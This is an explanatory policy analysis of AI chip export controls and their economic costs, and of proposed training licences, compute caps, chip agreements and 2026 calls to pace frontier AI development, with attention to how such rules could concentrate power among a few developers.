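If sellers can't send chips to China, more are available for everyone else, but this does not necessarily make them cheaper. Suppose a manufacturer can make 100 chips and has set a price at which buyers outside China want 110 and Chinese buyers want 15. Excluding China reduces the unfilled orders from 25 to 10. The manufacturer still has more orders than chips, so it has no reason to cut the price. The remaining buyers get their chips sooner, starting with those the manufacturer serves first.

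Tom's Hardware reports that hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products in the latest quarter, 71 percent more than a year earlier. Sales to all other data-centre customers grew by 195 percent to $47.5 billion. These growth rates imply that the hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's data-centre sales fell from about 69 percent to 56 percent in a year.

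However, the other customers include neoclouds, large industrial companies and leading AI laboratories that have begun to build their own data centres. Start-ups and universities are not the main customers in this group. A neocloud may rent most of its chips to a single large developer. Sales figures show who bought the chips, but working out whether small users benefited requires knowing who rented them and at what price.

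Access to finance also limits who can benefit from a shorter queue. IT Masters Mag's *Nvidia Q3 2027* reports that Kress wrote that many neoclouds and AI laboratories were growing faster than their finances could support. Nvidia had $32 billion of commitments connected with neoclouds. These depended on the companies raising enough money and installing the equipment on time. A university without such backing cannot buy a large cluster just because a Chinese company has lost its place in the queue. It could more easily rent some of the spare capacity in Asia, while that lasts.

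Start-ups that only use other companies' models depend less on chip prices. IT Masters Mag reported that the price of processing a fragment of text had fallen by almost 60 percent since May. Better software and newer chips can make each answer cheaper even while an hour on a chip becomes more expensive. A start-up that trains its own model benefits less, because it needs thousands of chips for weeks at a time.

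Some American politicians want to put domestic buyers first. The GAIN AI Act, a bill US senators proposed in 2025, would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before exporting them to China and certain other countries. H200 licences apply a weaker version of this idea by requiring a certification about American orders.

Such a priority would do little now because hardly any of these chips are going to China. Even the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong have less than 3 percent of the computing power that Epoch AI expected Nvidia to produce in 2026. A priority over buyers in Europe or the Gulf would free up far more chips, but it would give those buyers a reason to look for suppliers outside the United States.

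A right to buy first also leaves the price unchanged. If a chipmaker must offer 10,000 chips at $30,000 each to American buyers, a hyperscaler can buy all of them for $300 million, while a university department with $600,000 can buy at most 20, and the chipmaker may not want to sell so few. To help small users, a rule would have to reserve some chips for them, or a government could buy computing time and distribute it. Either policy could work without an export control.

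### A first estimate of the effect on growth

A rough estimate of what a restriction costs an economy needs only two numbers:

output lost ≈ computing power's share of output × the proportional rise in its price

Suppose a country spends 0.5 percent of its output on AI computing power and a restriction raises the price by 50 percent. To keep using the same amount, it must spend 0.75 percent. The extra 0.25 percent can't be spent on anything else, so the loss is about that much. These figures are invented, but they show why even a large price rise has a small immediate effect when the input makes up a small part of the economy.

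The rule works best for modest price rises when buyers can adjust. If they respond by using a fifth less computing power, the loss falls slightly, to about 0.23 percent. The country also loses less if its own data centres collect the higher price, because one part of the economy is paying another. If half of the price rise in the example goes to domestic owners as extra profit, the national loss is about 0.13 percent. The country loses the full amount if the extra money pays for smuggling or less efficient chips.

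The table shows how much the answer changes under other assumptions, which are also invented.

| What the restriction does | Loss of output |
|---|---|
| Raises the price of computing power by 50 percent | 0.25% |
| Takes 24 percent of computing power from companies that have no substitute and produce 2 percent of output | 0.48% |
| Keeps the country three months behind in a technology that adds 1 percent to output each year | 0.25% while the delay lasts |
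| Slows growth by 0.1 percentage points a year through weaker research | About 1% after ten years |

The simple rule fails in the second row. Based on share of spending, losing 24 percent of an input worth 0.5 percent of output should reduce output by only 0.12 percent. But if a company cannot work at all without computing power, losing 24 percent of that power reduces its output by 24 percent. An economy that has rebuilt much of its work around AI would therefore be more vulnerable than its spending on chips suggests.

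The last two rows differ in whether the yearly loss grows. A country that stays three months behind loses about the same fraction of output every year, but one whose research is slower every year falls further behind, so even a tiny reduction in growth eventually matters more than the price of chips. Nobody can tell from the first year's data which case applies, because both losses are too small to separate from ordinary changes in the economy.

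Long's $77 billion equals about 0.26 percent of US output in 2024, which was roughly $29 trillion. That would be an upper limit on the direct loss in the first year of a complete break, because some of the revenue pays foreign factories, and workers and machines can make other things. Under the present controls, with AI chips in short supply, the direct loss should be much smaller.

### What the studies assume about growth

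The studies by Crosignani and colleagues, CSIS, Long, and Bonnet and colleagues measure or simulate company accounts, research budgets, jobs and trade, but none measures the effect of restrictions on economic growth. Their dollar figures can't be added up to estimate that effect, because the $130 billion is a change in share values, the $77 billion is a year's hypothetical sales, and the $11.5 billion is a rise in other countries' exports.

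Models of the whole economy can capture further effects, but their results depend largely on their assumptions. Bonnet and colleagues cite two theoretical models in which the restricting country can benefit. In one, controls can be the best policy for a dominant country even if they destroy value for its own companies. In the other, which includes technology transfers, broad chip restrictions could make the restricting country better off.

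Long's simulation leaves out technology transfer. It assumes that sales to China pay for American research, so ending them weakens American companies. But if Chinese companies also learn how to compete from the products they buy, ending those sales protects some future American profits. A model that includes only the first effect will always show a loss for the United States, while one that includes both could show a loss or a gain, depending on how much Chinese companies learn.

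Selling advanced chips probably transfers less knowledge than selling the machines that make them. A developer can use an Nvidia chip for years without learning how to manufacture one, while a factory's engineers gain experience by running a foreign lithography machine. Selling chips also takes customers from Chinese chipmakers. The case that controls bring an economic gain is therefore stronger for equipment than for chips.

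### Weighing the cost against security

An economic loss does not by itself make the controls a mistake, because the US government did not introduce them to increase growth. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, an early 2025 analysis, American policymakers assumed that the controls would hold back Chinese chipmaking, keep Chinese AI companies mostly within their home market, and make other countries depend on American technology. They had accepted that China would become more self-reliant as a result.

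The first expectation has held up best, since Huawei's output remains far behind Nvidia's. The second has held up poorly for models, because people around the world now download Qwen and Kimi. Chinese chips, however, remain scarce abroad. The third is still uncertain. Malaysia depends heavily on American chips, but the switch-off of Anthropic's models in June 2026 gave even allies a reason to want alternatives.

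These benefits are hard to price. A government would accept a loss of many billions of dollars if it believed a three-month delay in China's military use of AI could prevent a war, but much less if it expected China to catch up anyway or to use its existing chips for the military first. The costs fall on a few companies and their workers, while any security benefit goes to the whole country. Crosignani and colleagues raise the possibility of compensating those companies, for example by increasing domestic demand for the goods they can no longer export.

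The cost of a control and its security benefit both depend on what other suppliers do. Suppose American equipment makers give up $2 billion a year of sales to Chinese factories. If no other country can supply similar machines, the factories go without them. If European and Japanese companies replace 90 percent of the machines, the American companies still lose $2 billion, but the control has only about a tenth of the effect. In a real case that Rhodium Group points to, American toolmakers had to withdraw their engineers from China's advanced chip factories after October 2022, while Dutch and Japanese companies could keep servicing the machines they had already installed there.

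## Licences and limits adopted for safety

Limits adopted for safety restrict a government's own developers, including some that have asked for them, whereas export controls restrict developers in another country. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic said it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. The same day its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law to slow the whole American industry. Critics fear that such laws would leave advanced AI to a few permitted companies.

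### How the limits would work

A licensing rule would require developers to get permission before a large training run. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketches how the US could build one from its reporting rule for runs above 10²⁶ operations, which was then in force. Companies would next have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually wait for approval, as rocket companies do before a launch. If a company refused to comply, the government could stop it from buying enough chips for a large cluster.

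A cap would limit every developer to the same maximum size of training run. Suppose the leader trains with 10²⁷ operations, and a follower trains with 10²⁶ but quadruples the size of its runs each year. If the cap is 10²⁷, the follower catches up in about 20 months. A cap could therefore spread power among the developers that can afford to reach it. But the leader could use its spare chips for experiments or customers, and its unpublished methods would become more valuable.

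Governments could also limit the supply of chips. Sastry and colleagues discuss a yearly production quota, which would raise prices and hurt buyers who already struggle to pay. Alternatively, a government could create a "compute reserve" by buying most of the best chips at market price and releasing them gradually. For example, officials might review the releases every six months and decide to fill only half of each order. This would give them great power over the pace of AI development.

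If developers agreed to pause training, each would gain by continuing while the others stopped. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this problem. A private agreement might also break competition law. According to a commentary in Lawfare, a coordinated pause is the kind of collaboration most likely to raise antitrust concerns. A law that bound every developer would avoid both problems, but if it stopped all training, it would also protect the models already on sale from new competitors.

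Most of these limits remain proposals. The EU AI Act requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations to assess risks and report serious incidents, but they don't need permission to train them. In the United States, a new law would need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* explains that President Trump opposes binding AI rules and that overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Democrats will have 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats, so they would need many Republican votes to override a veto.

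### The argument that licences concentrate power

Sastry and colleagues see computing power as a useful way to govern AI, but in 2024 they gave an early warning that this could centralise power. They noted that control over computing was still fairly widely distributed, and that giving a regulator authority over large clusters would centralise control of an increasingly important resource. Corporations might then try to use the state's power for their own ends through regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates.

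Licensing may favour large developers because applicants of any size need safety tests, security staff and lawyers. If these cost $20 million, they add 20 percent to the cost of a $100 million training run but only 0.4 percent to that of a $5 billion one. Compliance with export rules similarly weighs most on smaller data centres. A start-up that spends $30 million a month would also use up $90 million during a three-month review, while an established company could keep selling its existing models. The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026) adds that a large laboratory can absorb the cost of mandatory testing and of protecting its weights, but a publisher of open-weight models mostly can't.

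Regulators must decide what counts as safe, and many of the experts on that question work for the companies that need licences. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters and has moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). If a standard required isolated clusters and a large safety team, Anthropic would already have much of what it needed, while a new entrant would have to start from nothing. The standard could favour Anthropic in this way even if everyone who drafted it sincerely cared about safety.

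Governments may also exempt their own projects. The EU AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a licensing law had a similar exemption, a defence ministry could commission a favoured company to train a model that no other company could legally train.

The few permitted developers would then face less competition and could charge more. A government that relied on them for defence or public services would find it hard to withdraw their licences. Officials could also threaten the licence of a company that refused them a favour. Sastry and colleagues also warn that criminals or hostile states could try to take over a remote off switch for chips or steal central records of who uses them.

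These steps are plausible, but there are no past training-run licences to test them against, because none of the schemes discussed here has operated. How much power the schemes would concentrate depends heavily on the threshold and on who grants the licences.

### What defenders of licensing reply

A high threshold might not affect small firms at all. Sastry and colleagues wrote that renting enough computing power for 10²⁶ operations would cost at least $100 million, which only large companies could afford. Under their own assumptions that an H100 costs $5.60 an hour and runs at 30 percent of its peak speed, the cost would be about $520 million. At that rate, $100 million would buy roughly the 2 × 10²⁵ operations that they list for GPT-4.

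The same run would cost about $140 million if the chips ran at 40 percent of peak speed and each rented for $2 an hour, the price DeepSeek assumed for its own. A start-up with Moonshot's income of more than $1 billion a year could pay that. The threshold therefore no longer exempts every start-up, though it still exempts universities and most small companies.

Belfield expects compliance to cost a small fraction of what a leading model costs, and only a few companies would need approval, once or twice a year. This answers complaints about fees well, but it is a weaker answer to complaints about delay or about a regulator that refuses newcomers.

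Fewer developers might also be easier to oversee, because a team of inspectors can examine four laboratories more closely than forty. Sastry and colleagues suggest that one international project could be an efficient way to make AI safe if each additional developer adds large upfront safety and security costs. But they also give the opposing argument that separate teams can try different approaches and learn from one another. With a single project, one mistaken belief about safety could affect every leading model.

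Unrestricted competition also seems to concentrate computing power, given the hyperscalers' 71 percent share. Belfield expects the largest training runs to cost $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade if past trends continue. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that deregulation serves powerful companies and that well-designed rules need not slow innovation. Much of the research on whether rules slow innovation concerns environmental rules, so it is weak evidence about AI licences.

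If rising costs would reduce ten developers to five anyway, and a licensing law leaves four, the law has removed one developer, not six.

### Why a fixed threshold stops working

If efficiency triples each year, as in the earlier calculations of delay, the operations needed for a given capability after t years are

operations needed = 10²⁶ / 3ᵗ

The table also gives the cost of renting H100s at $2 an hour and 40 percent of peak speed.

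| Years from now | Operations needed | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | $140 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | $46 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | $15 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | $5 million |

A training run that now takes 145 days on 20,000 H100s could be matched in two years by one that takes the same time on about 2,200. A law that still applied only from 10²⁶ operations would then no longer cover the capability that had worried legislators. To keep covering it, legislators would have to lower the limit to 1.1 × 10²⁵, which would bring in developers that spend $15 million on a run and, if chips became cheaper, even smaller developers.

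Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, criticises the EU for fixing its threshold at 10²⁵ even though the largest training runs keep growing. He cites a group of researchers who recommend raising it to 10²⁶ and reviewing it regularly. The EU can change the threshold, but the law has no formula for adjusting it automatically.

Whether to raise or lower a threshold depends on the danger. A regulator worried about one ability, such as designing a dangerous virus, must lower the threshold as that ability takes less computing power to achieve. A regulator worried about unknown abilities in the strongest models can raise it as those models grow, leaving smaller developers alone. Sastry and colleagues accept that controls may only delay the spread of an ability, and suggest using the delay to prepare defences.

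### Operations, spending or size

A threshold based on training operations is simple to write into law but can miss developers who train efficiently. DeepSeek's V3 used a third of the operations in the EU's threshold, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model used about four times the threshold and was no better than V3 on many tests. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, adds to the problem because it can produce a capable model with fewer operations.

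A limit based on spending always spares developers with little money. But training a model with a dangerous capability would drop below a spending limit even sooner than below a limit on operations, because more efficient algorithms reduce both measures and cheaper chips reduce spending further. Spending is also easier to disguise, since a cloud company that trains on its own chips can choose the price it charges itself. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that combined a cost threshold of $100 million with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but the governor vetoed it.

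The California law that took effect in January 2026 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The revenue threshold spares small companies the heaviest paperwork, but revenue is a poor measure of what a company can build. A company that had raised as much money as DeepSeek could train a powerful model before it sold anything.

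Basing duties on both the number of operations used in training and the developer's size seems the best choice for limiting concentration, but it leaves some capable small developers with lighter duties. A regulator could test their models before release without requiring a licence for training.

All these measures depend on honest reporting. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the UK have no independent technical means of checking the operations that developers report. Chips that count their own operations securely would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue more optimistically that independent auditors can verify limits on development. An auditor with access to a cooperative company's records needs less new technology than an inspector who must catch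 violations by a hostile state.

### Belfield's four institutions

Belfield proposes combining domestic licences with three international institutions. An International AI Agency would set safety standards, inspect for compliance and promote access to AI, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear power. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. A partnership between the US government, its allies and leading companies would train the largest models.

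The chip agreement could work with few members because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the crucial stages of production. Excluded countries could not rely on stockpiles for long, since new chips quickly outperform old ones. Belfield points out that the agreement would let countries regain access to chips by adopting the rules, whereas the US controls at the time gave China no such option.

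Poorer countries could still lose access to chips. A government might want to regulate AI but lack the staff for an agency that could pass inspection. Sastry and colleagues warn that withholding chips from countries with weak administrations would fall mainly on less developed ones. The agreement would therefore need to pay for training and inspectors in those countries if it were meant to exclude only unsafe developers.

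The joint project would concentrate power far more. It would begin with a pilot and could eventually have first or exclusive claim on each new generation of chips. Belfield would not ban private training runs, but companies outside the project would have to train smaller models or build on the project's models. He acknowledges that the number of leading projects could fall "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". If the four had equal shares beforehand, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for the largest training runs would rise from 2,500 to 10,000.

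Belfield argues that including allies and companies would make misuse less likely, because no leader could easily act in secret. But he expects the US government to make the final decisions after consulting its partners, and to keep the clusters in the United States. A dissatisfied partner could leave, but would lose access to the best models. The threat of leaving would mainly give influence to countries such as the Netherlands and Taiwan, whose companies supply things the project could not do without.

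People in member countries could use the joint project's models over a network, or licensed companies and public agencies could run copies. Belfield leaves the terms for countries outside the project largely to future research. He ranks a joint project as less feasible than a private or national one, so domestic licences and chip agreements are more likely to come first.

### The 2026 calls to pace development

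In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that politics was moving too slowly for AI. He wanted mandatory tests for risks such as cyber attacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

The following month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026), but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given place may build AI above a specified level of capability.

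Lifland and colleagues suggest starting with American rules and expanding them internationally. They argue that a domestic slowdown would also slow Chinese developers, who would have weaker American models to copy. This is plausible given how much Chinese developers rely on distillation. But they also make progress independently, so they would probably still narrow the gap during an American pause.

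Amodei's November essay went further, proposing rules requiring companies to assess risks before each training run and to have their models tested by government agencies or licensed independent organisations. A regulator could ban the release of a dangerous model. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he also wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop its successors, with an agency able to extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own models, with an exemption for safety research.

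The waiting period could reduce concentration among developers. If a company produced a new leading model every six months, it could not use that model to improve the next one for a third to half of that time. A competitor whose models did not advance the frontier would not have to wait if Congress copied that part of Anthropic's rule. But the law would have to define clearly what it forbade. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether using an AI programmer to improve a training system would count.

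Testing and bans on release would work more like licences, so the argument about fixed costs also applies to them. A commentary in Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly said regulation should spare smaller companies that are not at the frontier. This exemption would protect those companies only until they tried to catch up with Anthropic. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that the rules would let incumbents shut out new competitors, and that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would have power over AI.

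Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in a stock market listing 11 days before the essay appeared, so it has a large interest in the outcome. Its voluntary delay is some evidence that it is willing to bear costs itself. Neither fact shows whether a law would help or hurt new companies.

OpenAI published its own proposals on the same day. It wants limits on how far AI can surpass human intelligence, with new safeguards before each threshold. It also wants common standards, so companies that take time over safety do not fall behind faster ones.

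| Proposal | Who needs permission | Who is exempt | How outsiders gain access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's domestic licence | Developers of the largest models | Developers below the threshold | Apply for approval |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Countries importing many advanced chips | Buyers of ordinary chips | Adopt the standards and pass inspection |
| Belfield's joint project | Companies and agencies running copies | Private developers of smaller models | Use the model over a network or join |
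| Amodei's November rules | Frontier developers, before release | Smaller companies, by his stated aim | Pass official or independent tests |
| Employees' statement | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

OpenAI's essay is too general to place in the table. Both the essay and the employees' statement could lead to laws that open or close the market, depending on details their supporters have not settled.

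### Remedies for concentration

Independent licensing would address regulatory capture most directly. Outside testers are independent only if the developer cannot choose them or threaten their income. A government could charge all licensed developers a fee and assign testers to them at random. It could also limit the harm to start-ups from delays by setting a deadline for each decision and letting rejected applicants appeal. Sastry and colleagues recommend public consultation, protection for whistle-blowers, internal inspectors, consumer advocates and review by courts.

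The same rules should apply to government projects, and the agency that issues licences should have no part in building the models. Otherwise, officials could refuse a competitor a licence to protect their own project. Some military details would have to stay secret, but independent inspectors with security clearance could still check them.

A sunset clause would make a law expire unless legislators renewed it. This would force a debate about thresholds that had become too high or too low, though Sastry and colleagues recommend a review at least once a year in any case. A sunset clause would do less about companies that are already entrenched. Those that held licences would have the most money and the best reason to lobby for renewal, and the law's expiry wouldn't take away the customers and chips they had gained under it.

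Public computing power would help researchers more than it would help developers hoping to rival the incumbents. A public cluster of 2,000 H100s would take about four years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Completing one such run each year would take about 8,000 H100s and cost some $140 million a year. A rich country could afford this, but the developer would still need a licence, and the best models may require far larger runs. Universities could use a smaller cluster to test licensed models and challenge the standards that incumbents helped write. For poorer countries, Sastry and colleagues suggest reserving part of existing data centres at subsidised prices, which would be quicker than building new ones.

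The economic gains could be shared even if only a few developers remained. Licensed companies might have to sell access on equal terms, or a joint project could give its members part of its income. But customers would still depend on whoever controlled the model, as Anthropic's customers did when it switched off two models in June 2026. A member country that ran its own copy would be safer from losing access, though each copy would give thieves another place to steal the weights. The country would still need a vote in the project to influence which models came next.
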